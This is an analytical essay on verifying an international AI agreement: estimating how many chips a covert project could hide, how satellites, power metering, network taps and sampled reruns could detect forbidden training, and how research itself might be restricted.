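Suppose that satellites have a 60 percent chance of finding a certain site, electricity records 40 percent, sales records 50 percent and informants 30 percent. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has published reliable ones. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all four miss the site is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.084, so together they have about a 92 percent chance of finding it, compared with 60 percent for the best single method.

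Multiplying the methods' chances of failure is valid only if one method's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. A state planning a secret site would look for precautions that defeat several methods at once. If it put the chips inside a working factory that already had heavy cooling and a steady power load, both satellites and electricity records could fail to reveal them. If both did, sales records and informants would have a combined detection chance of 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65 percent. If strict secrecy also silenced the informants, only sales records would remain, and the chance of missing the site would have risen from 8 percent to 50 percent.

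Koopmanschap and Barten treat visual surveillance and electricity monitoring as independent, reasoning that a building can look normal and still draw an abnormal amount of power. But an intelligent opponent would choose a building where both its appearance and its power use are normal, so the combined figure is best read as an upper limit. Methods that use different kinds of evidence, such as a manufacturer's sales records and a satellite image, are less likely to fail together than two ways of observing the same building.

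Repeated observation has the same problem. If a satellite has a 10 percent chance of detecting a site each month, and each month's chance is independent, it has a 72 percent chance of detecting the site within a year. But a building that looks like a warehouse in January will probably still look like one in December, so the actual chance is likely lower.

### What a hidden site could train

Whether the detection limit is good enough depends on what a site just below it could do. Earlier calculations used a figure of about 10^15 useful operations per second for an H100 in training. A hidden cluster would probably do worse because it would have mixed hardware and no support from the manufacturer, so a more cautious figure is 4 × 10^14. This is about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed on 16-bit numbers, or 20 percent of the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses to define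 an H100-equivalent.

At that speed, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast by an American nonprofit. The hidden cluster would reach that total in

(2 × 10^25) ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The table shows the same calculation for other sizes and totals.

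| Hidden H100s | 10^24 FLOP (ban in the MIRI draft) | 2 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP (estimate for GPT-5) | 10^27 FLOP (loosest proposed ban) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 19 months | 5.2 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 58 days | 6 months | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 6 days | 19 days | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 28 hours | 4 days | 58 days |

A single site small enough for satellites to miss would therefore probably be unable to break a ban at 10^27 FLOP. But a cluster a tenth the size of the smallest one that satellites can reliably detect could break a ban at 10^24 FLOP within a month.

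The comparison with GPT-4 understates what 10,000 hidden chips could produce today, because developers now get far more from the same compute. A covert project could use that many chips to repeat the training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in 17 days. However, the table counts only the final training run. Developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments to decide what to train, and a covert project would have to run these on the same chips.

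A forbidden training run on 10,000 chips may last only two months, so the months of construction and equipment deliveries before it offer a better chance to detect the data center than the run itself.

### How better algorithms shrink the site

If a dangerous model needs a hidden site with N chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, after t years it needs N ÷ g^t chips for a run of the same length. The table starts from 10,000 chips and runs from the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues assume to the highest estimate Barnett cites:

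| Years from now | 3x a year | 10x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 1,000 | 170 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 370 | 10 | Less than 1 |

The figures in the last column soon become unrealistic, because a large model needs more than three chips just to hold its parameters in memory. Progress may reach a rate of 60 in one burst but cannot continue at that rate for long. Even at the lowest rate, though, work that now requires a facility satellites can find would, within about two years, fit in one that uses the same kind of chillers as a hotel.

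A looser ban would stay enforceable for longer. To reach 10^27 FLOP in six months, a cheater would need about 160,000 H100s at the cautious speed. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a model that takes this much compute today could be trained on 10,000 chips in the same six months after two and a half years of progress. At a tenfold yearly rate, that point would come after 14 months, and at 60-fold, after eight. The parties could lower the legal threshold each year to keep the same model forbidden, but the lower threshold would apply to sites that their satellites could no longer detect.

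Two other developments would make detection harder. Newer chips perform more operations in the same space, although a covert project could get them only if the tracking of new chips failed. Researchers are also finding ways to train a model over slow connections, which would let several small sites do the work of a large one. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would be much harder to find by satellite than one with 10,000, though they would need more staff and give more chances for someone to reveal the project.

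These calculations assume that the people running the covert project have the improved methods. They could copy anything that others publish, but would have to discover the rest themselves with limited compute. If an agreement slowed research everywhere, the required site would shrink more slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that once ordinary university hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement can work without trust, because any party could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects this problem to become pressing within a few decades. If the number of chips needed kept falling threefold each year, it would drop from 160,000 to 100 in less than seven years, so his estimate depends on holding back algorithmic progress.

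### How many chips would escape

Nobody has tested a search on this scale, so estimates of how many chips would stay hidden are informed guesses, and they come from people who favor an agreement. A member of MIRI's governance team guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the controls in the organization's draft treaty, including chips that states hide before the treaty starts and gaming processors that they adapt for AI. That range is about 0.05 to 2.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count.

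The other estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It recommends Plan A, a deal between the United States and China in 2029 that would pause AI development briefly, then let it continue slowly in data centers that both sides inspect. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how the search would work. First, companies that had bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would declare them. Within a year, the parties would account for the chips of every company holding more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, by then about 2,800 H100-equivalents. About 1 percent of sales would remain untraceable, mainly because of smuggling and discarded chips. Satellite images would lead investigators to half of these chips, and the governments would offer money and amnesty to anyone who handed over the rest.

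Summaries of the plan give slightly different figures. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Hamamoto points out that in the scenario itself, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, write that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that states could declare. That concentration would not by itself stop a state from leaving one of those data centers off its list.

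The project's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range is meant to have an 80 percent chance of containing the true value, and it assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range equals 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

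Two more specific figures, 1.5 million and 500,000, have caused confusion. The median estimate of what a covert project could acquire is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that the other side finds it. The authors give China 500,000 in a branch of the story in which it cheats. These are 0.75 and 0.25 percent of the world total, so both fall inside the range. The 1.5 percent in Alexander's account would be 3 million, slightly above the top of the range.

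The estimates from MIRI and the AI Futures Project overlap almost completely when expressed as shares of the world's chips. The numbers of chips differ mostly because Plan A begins when the world has ten times as many. This is an argument for making an agreement early, since the same percentage error would leave far fewer chips hidden.

### Whether a covert project could win

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A co-author of the plan, discussing *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of criticism by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, expects a covert project to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. He gives it around a 10 percent chance of matching top human experts in every field before 2040 without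 being detected. He puts the chance that the deal itself collapses or seriously weakens by then at about 50 percent.

The delay of more than a decade is compatible with the training times above because it depends on what the covert project has to achieve. With 500,000 H100s, the project could violate even the loosest proposed ban in 58 days. This would not be decisive under Plan A, because the legal projects have vastly more compute and keep advancing, but under a complete halt the same training run could put the cheater ahead of everyone else. The estimate is therefore good evidence that a managed slowdown could survive some cheating, but much weaker evidence that a ban on large training runs could.

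Critics of the plan object to the forecast. One commenter on Mowshowitz's survey argued that millions of legal AIs at the level of top experts would lead to superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040. Another asked what would happen if a covert project found a radically more efficient design, perhaps one modeled on the brain. The author replied that such leaps are rare and that people have long tried to copy the brain without success. But a forecast based on past progress is least reliable for this kind of discovery, and a halt lasting decades leaves more time for one.

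Plan A would also make almost all AI research public, so a covert project could copy new methods without spending compute to discover them. Plan A acknowledges that published algorithms are available to everybody, and tries to limit the benefit to covert projects by allowing progress mainly through more compute, which they cannot download.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog thought the covert scenario much more likely than 10 percent. The commenter argued that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its covert project failed, because the deal would still slow the United States. This is a good reason to expect an attempt, but it does not make the attempt more likely to reach expert-level AI. The argument also leaves out what China would lose if the United States discovered the project and resumed development at full speed.

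During a complete halt, the other parties would have little idea how far a hidden group had got. MIRI's staff have discussed, but not endorsed, a supervised project that would use only as many chips as a cheater might have, to find out what those chips could achieve. The project would give the parties a better estimate of the danger, but they would have to carry out some of the research they had agreed to stop.

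Finally, the search would leave even honest states under suspicion. In Plan A, about half a percent of compute sales would still be unexplained after the satellite search. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, that is about a million, twice the size of the covert project in the story. Much of it would be scrapped or badly recorded hardware, but an innocent government could not prove that, so it would be hard to tell apart from a guilty one giving the same explanation.

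## Checking what declared data centers are used for

Once a state has declared a data center, the other side knows where the chips are but not what their owner does with them. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one (inference). An agreement that limited training would still let companies sell inference, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart.

Suppose that a company declares a site with 10,000 H100s and says that it uses them only for inference. At the speed assumed earlier for chips in ordinary use, about 10^15 operations per second each, the site could break the proposed limits in these times:

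| Training banned above | Time the whole site would need | Share of the site's yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 28 hours | 0.3 percent |
| 10^25 FLOP | 12 days | 3 percent |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3.2 years | More than three years' worth |

Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.7 percent of the year's work to rule out a breach of the strictest ban. Much cruder checks would be enough for the loosest ban, unless many declared sites each did part of the same run.

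### Counting and guarding the chips

Inspectors would start by counting the chips, checking them for tampering and installing cameras to show that none leave. In a MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think this could begin immediately if the host state agreed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously. It cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues, who consider its highest level not yet feasible. That level adds short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. Today's inspections would therefore work better against a careless company than against a government that had prepared for them.

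Between visits, inspectors could leave tamper-evident seals on the equipment. In the MIRI working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that any seal will reliably withstand tampering by a highly capable state in the near future, and treats seals as a backup to cameras, sensors and possibly vetted guards.

Chips could also report their own location, which would reduce the need for visits. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study explains that a chip exchanges messages with several servers, and the delay shows roughly how far the chip is from each one. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. This can distinguish Malaysia from northern China but not one building from another.

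The chip proves its identity by signing its messages with a secret key stored inside it. A well-resourced attacker could extract the key and use it to make another device answer from the declared location. Location checks therefore need better protection against tampering before one state can rely on them against another. They may be good enough sooner against smugglers, the main target of the Chip Security Act's tracking requirement.

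### Records the operator cannot rewrite

A chip count shows how much compute the site has. The company would also keep a log of every job to show how it used that compute, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Inspectors would check that the log is accurate and that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000, so less than 4 percent of the month's chip-hours could remain unexplained.

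A dishonest company could rewrite its log later. To prevent this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting network taps on every cable between the data center and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the company keeps the data. Inspectors later pick a hash at random, and the company has to produce the data that match it, which it can't do if it has altered them.

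The company also needs to know that the tap isn't sending its secrets abroad. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fiber, gives the company a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is being sent. The company could itself hide messages to the outside in the timing of its traffic or in unused parts of the data packets, so the proposed device evens out the timing and overwrites those parts.

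These taps are meant to keep the results of a forbidden training run from leaving the building, but they would not stop the run itself. Guards are also needed to make sure nobody carries out a disk or installs a hidden radio link. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Rerunning a random sample

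Hashes show that the company has not changed a record since making it, but the record may have been false from the start. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the declared work on a machine they trust and compare the results. If a share s of the records is false and inspectors rerun n of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − s)^n.

| Share of records that are false | 300 reruns | 3,200 reruns | 30,000 reruns |
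|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 percent | 26% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01 percent | 3% | 27% | 95% |

The number of reruns needed depends on the share of records that are false and hardly at all on the total number. With the same share of false records, a site that handles a billion requests a month needs about as many reruns as one that handles a million. If the company in the example spread a run of 10^24 FLOP over a year and falsified 0.3 percent of its records to hide it, 1,000 reruns would have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

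The formula assumes that the company cannot predict which records the inspectors will choose and that every record covers about the same amount of compute. If record sizes varied, the company could put the whole training run into one large false record. Inspectors could avoid this by sampling chip-hours instead of records. They would also have to sample often, because a monthly check would probably come too late to stop a 28-hour run.

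Rerunning a job is useful only if an honest job gives the same result twice. AI chips round numbers, and the rounding can vary with the order of the calculations, so a cheater could blame a mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that an inspector can exactly reproduce the results of current inference software, as long as the inspector knows certain details of the original run. This makes the excuse much weaker for inference. For training, inspectors would rerun only parts of a job, and they still lack good tests for code and data designed to fool a partial check.

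Equipment faults would still cause some false alarms. If one honest rerun in 10,000 failed for technical reasons, 3,200 reruns would have a 27 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure the usual errors beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch before anyone calls it cheating.

Neither government would trust the other's chips in the machine that does the reruns. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, without altering the visible layout. According to Cankaya, specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The working draft instead proposes placing one machine from each side in the company's building and giving both the same data. A result would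 leave the building only if the two machines' outputs match.

Inspectors could also have servers erase their memory periodically, so that a secretly trained model could not remain there. *Memory Wipes* (2026), by the engineering company Amodo Design, describes first experiments with Nvidia's H200 and estimates that a provable wipe of a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow to write, but only 43 minutes without the disks. Frequent wipes would therefore be practical only for servers without disks of their own.

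### Measuring power

Reruns test the work a company has declared. To find undeclared work, inspectors could measure the chips' power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference lacks this rhythm because the mix of customer requests keeps changing.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 could reveal undeclared training. A sensor clamped around the power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson gave a detection program examples of only the permitted work, inference and idling, and had it flag everything else. The program caught all 188 bursts of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted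 work.

The method's weak point is the inspectors' reference recording of permitted work. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. The program then completely missed a training job that shared the chip with inference, and it gave no warning that it had stopped working. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the reference recording closely and regularly test the program with training jobs that resemble the permitted work. An alarm also proves only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be harmless.

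The test used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, and disguises that did not adapt to the detector. An earlier experiment suggests that better disguises would weaken detection more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 ordinary and 680 disguised samples of an Nvidia H200 chip's current. According to Kimpson, their program recognized training with 97 percent accuracy on unfamiliar models, but one disguise cut its detection rate to between 48 and 88 percent until they added a further test. Monitoring Chinese data centers that use Huawei's chips would require new recordings and tests.

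One meter on a building's power supply would be simpler than a sensor on every chip. In a simulation by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), described in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, such a meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the meter still caught at least 87 percent of these runs over a full day. In small-scale training, the disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent. The power data were entirely simulated, so the method still needs to be tested in a real data center.

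Inspectors could also use a site's power use to estimate its total compute, but less precisely. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* (2026) aims for an error of at most 10 percent on H100s. In the example, an error of 10 percent would be 1,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 days but would need 32 years to perform 10^27.

### Limiting traffic and building checks into chips

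Scher and Thiergart consider limits on network traffic especially promising. The company would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. Customers could still get their answers, because text takes up little space. But training a large model across many groups would be very slow, because the groups have to exchange updates to all its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, a single exchange at 10 megabytes per second would take 28 hours.

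This method needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the company's code. But a group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months without exchanging data with other groups, so the method works better for enforcing higher compute limits. Techniques for training over slow connections would also weaken these traffic limits, and *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that such techniques can make the activity at each site look like ordinary, non-AI computing.

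Monitoring features inside the chip could in principle give inspectors the most complete record of its work. Many chips already have related security features, such as one that lets them start only with approved software. But a state would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and the parties might have to replace existing chips that are not secure enough. An intermediate option is to attach a separate, tamper-resistant processor that monitors an existing chip. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years.

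### How soon this could work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines these methods into six layers of verification. The technical layers are chip features, network taps, and physical sensors such as power meters. The human layers are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence services. In a complete version, each layer could verify an agreement by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

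The layers that depend on people could start with little preparation, but they have the same limits as informants in the search for hidden sites. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially. Network taps and power sensors both fail if someone can tamper with them unnoticed, so the layers are not fully independent. The proposal covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but a project with 1,000 chips can break the strictest ban in 12 days.

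*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data center computing today, but that states could do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install specialized monitoring hardware in data centers and build a mutually verified data center that could check confidential work without revealing it. The report reaches this conclusion even while assuming that developers can train models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. It also concludes that verification of AI in weapons would remain limited even after five years of work, so Russia's drones would be harder to monitor than its data centers.

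The Oxford forecast is an expert judgment about equipment that does not yet exist as a complete system. The advances of 2026 make the forecast more plausible, but they are separate parts that have been tested on single chips, simulated or only described on paper. Lucid Computing cites a review by Amodo Design that ranks testing against deliberate attacks among the least developed areas of the field. In Lucid's 18-month project, one team will build a monitoring system and another will try to break it.

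### Why a limit on training may not be enough

Even if inspectors could perfectly distinguish training from inference, a state could make its AI more capable without a forbidden training run. Reasoning models answer hard problems better when they reason for longer, which counts as inference. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 36 billion active parameters, like Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra, would use about 7 × 10^15 FLOP for a 100,000-token chain of reasoning. With 10^24 FLOP, a state could generate about 140 million such chains, and none of this compute would count toward a limit on training.

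Inference can also feed into training. Developers let a model attempt many problems, then train on the successful attempts. Most of the compute may go into generating the attempts, and a treaty that counted only the final training would miss that compute. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that states may eventually have to regulate inference and later stages of training too.

Training limits would still be useful, because longer reasoning works much better in a model that is already strong. But as inference became more important, inspectors would need to know which models a company ran and for what purpose, not just whether it was training. For this reason, Cankaya's draft proposes keeping evidence of every use of a model. Such records contain customers' questions and company secrets, so governments would be far less willing to let a rival check them than a power meter.

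### What inspectors would learn

A state that complies with an agreement can still have good reasons to refuse inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. They argue that a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival complies, but that this access can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reassures the inspecting state without endangering the inspected one. This is hardest to achieve when satellites can't verify compliance and when permitted and forbidden work take place in the same building.

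Daley places data centers between missile silos, which are easy to recognize from above and have one purpose, and fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centers are large and visible, but one may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the military at once. An inspector checking for forbidden training could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organizes its work. In China and Russia, a chip count might expose smuggling routes, because investigators can use serial numbers to trace chips to their original buyer.

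The conflict is sharpest now because the methods that already work are the most intrusive. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that is still missing. A government that wanted an agreement next year would therefore have to admit many more foreign inspectors than one that could wait for reliable taps and sensors.

Daley argues that AI also makes the conflict worse over time. Better AI systems can detect more violations, but they can also extract more secrets from the same data, including data that a rival stored years earlier. A state that fears this will share less. Its rival is then less sure that it is complying and asks for more access, which increases the fear. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

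This argument is plausible but rests on analogies with earlier arms control. Better analysis might also let inspectors reach the same confidence with less data, which would ease the conflict. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the parties can limit what each measurement reveals.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments would also have to decide how much certainty they need. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

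Each government chose its number based on how much risk of cheating and of spying it would accept, since science did not dictate either one. If there had been 50 suspicious tremors in a year and one had been a test, three randomly chosen inspections would have had a 6 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 14 percent chance. The real chances depended on how well other evidence narrowed the search, but neither number could have guaranteed success. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections. A compromise on five inspections might not have saved the full ban, because the governments disagreed about other issues too.

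Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same kind of choice. The sampling formula gives the chance of catching a violation with 300 or 3,200 reruns, but negotiators would have to decide what chance is high enough. Opponents of an agreement could always describe a way of cheating that inspectors might miss. Opponents of the test ban pointed to a real technique, muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. They emphasized the assumptions under which it would work best, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be to carry out.

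### Ways to reveal less

Supporters of verification have several answers to the problem of secrecy. One is to design checks that reveal only whether a company has complied. Under Cankaya's proposal, confidential data would never leave the building. Inspectors outside would get hashes and a short verdict, and the company could see everything that was sent. A dishonest inspector's machine could still leak one bit of information with each fault it deliberately caused, so the parties would limit how many faults they tolerate.

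Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could eventually replace the machines that do the reruns. Cankaya keeps them as a backup plan until the technology matures. Even a perfect proof would protect only the data it covers, and Daley notes that intelligence services could still combine the verdicts with satellite images, hiring and other public information.

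Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data center, possibly in a neutral country, that neither side would control alone. Both sides could check sensitive work there. Scher and Thiergart say such shared computing infrastructure would be hard to achieve. A company would also have to send its most valuable data to the center. Cankaya's paired machines would not require sending the data elsewhere, but guards and inspectors would have to protect the machines at every monitored site.

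Daley also recommends that experts from both sides test monitoring systems together before their governments negotiate. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast for that, so Daley suggests short rounds of tests, which could begin unofficially or in each country separately. The experts would measure what each system detects, how quickly it detects it and what sensitive information it reveals. American and Chinese engineers could start with a power meter on a data center that does no secret work, where a failure would harm neither side.

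## Restricting research itself

Inspectors can count chips and measure their power use, but an idea for a better training method uses no power and can be sent by email. The work behind it also looks like ordinary computer science. An engineer making an existing chatbot cheaper to run may use the same chips, code and mathematics as one making the next frontier model cheaper to train. Nobody can take back a result once other people know it, so confiscating an illegal cluster would not erase what its owners had learned from it.

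*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 measures that could help, from paid informants to software that reads a laboratory's code. Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty, is still unsure how easily states could check that research had stopped, and considers secret data centers the hardest problem.

### What would count as restricted research

Under the MIRI draft, an office within the treaty body would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Laboratories could continue controlled research under monitoring, but every member state would have to prevent prohibited research on its territory. The draft explicitly permits work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate models, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

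Researchers often can't tell in advance which side of that line their work will fall on. Google's researchers tested the transformer mainly on translation, which sounds like a permitted application, but the architecture became the basis of nearly all general-purpose models. MIRI concedes that it does not yet have a "good, specific, and operationalized definition" of restricted research. Scher's later paper examines how to verify a ban but doesn't specify what the ban should cover.

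This gap matters for enforcement abroad because a government that wants to continue a project can declare it permitted, whereas a company that misjudges a vague rule risks prosecution. Foreign inspectors would then have to win an argument about computer science before they could accuse anyone of cheating. The treaty office could revise the categories as the field changed, but each revision would start more of these arguments.

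### How little computing a new method needs

Governments could police AI research by policing chips if every useful experiment needed a large cluster. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines whether useful experiments do need one. It lists 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose developers described their training in detail. All 36 concern pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

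For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The transformer's inventors, for example, used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips and about 4 × 10^19 operations (FLOP). Sixteen H100s could repeat all their experiments in about 42 minutes. Nine innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a model to prove that they worked, though a few of them needed hundreds of chips for a short time.

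The table uses the appendix of *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* to count how many innovations would have been possible under various limits. The hardware counts cover only 23 innovations because Barnett could not determine the chip speed for the other 13.

| Limit on the researchers | Innovations within the limit |
|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 13 of 23 |
| 16 H100s | 15 of 23 |
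| 128 H100s | 20 of 23 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 of 36 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 of 36 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 of 36 |

About two thirds of the innovations with known hardware needed no more than 16 H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft allows outside declared facilities. The draft's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would not have stopped any of the 36 innovations.

The hardware result is less certain than the result for total operations. Hardware data is missing for 13 innovations, including 10 of the 12 that used more than 10^22 FLOP, and the developers of those 10 probably had larger clusters. If all 13 had needed more than 16 H100s, the share of innovations within that limit would fall from 65 to 42 percent. Barnett also counts only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. But most developers of the published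 innovations had plenty of chips and little reason to use fewer, so some could probably have managed with less hardware.

The computation used per innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use around 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and limits on chips would obstruct more research than they do now.

Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, and his data support this. In 2021, researchers at a Chinese company introduced rotary position embedding, a way of telling a model the order of words, using hardware about as fast as a single H100. Both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use the method. Russia has at least 2,000 H100-equivalents by the earlier estimate, which is also enough for most algorithmic research.

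### Proving a result at large scale

A method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large model. Scher cites industry researchers who say this happens to many promising ideas, so a laboratory needs larger tests to learn which ones are worth using. Monitoring is more likely to detect those tests than the small experiments.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives this argument some experimental support. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small transformers and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. Other improvements, whose effects they estimated from the literature,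 added less than another factor of 10, so the total efficiency gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

They attribute most of the remaining gain to two changes that help more as models grow. One was the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The other was a better division of compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. But the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the conclusions about frontier models are extrapolations.

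These results are compatible with Barnett's. The transformer took little compute to discover and already had an advantage in small models, but only developers with a lot of compute could get the full benefit. A covert project could likewise find good ideas on a few chips and then struggle to select and exploit them.

The MIRI draft tries to take advantage of this with an approved list of training methods. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the code, and inspectors or their software would check it for methods not on the list. By default the list would include all major known methods, so a new one would be evidence of restricted research even if nobody had found the laboratory that developed it.

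This list is probably the most useful tool for policing research at declared data centers in China. It does not depend on Chinese courts or on anyone's willingness to talk, though inspectors would still need the workload checks described earlier to confirm that the submitted code was the code that ran. The list would have no effect in Russia unless Russia joined the agreement.

An approved list also can't stop tests on undeclared chips. At the cautious speed assumed earlier for covert sites, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in seven hours and 10^23 in three days. Only seven of Barnett's 36 innovations took more than 10^23 FLOP.

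Researchers might also have less need for large tests during a long halt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that steadily growing compute budgets may have led researchers to find methods that favor large training runs. Under a lasting limit, they might instead develop methods that make better use of small runs.

### Watching researchers and laboratories

Few enough people can advance the frontier that each could be monitored. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for general AI, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model. A member of MIRI's governance team guesses that algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on it. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, the number of chips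 needed for a dangerous model falls tenfold in 2.1 years. By this very rough guess, monitoring that stopped those researchers' work could stretch that to 6.3 years.

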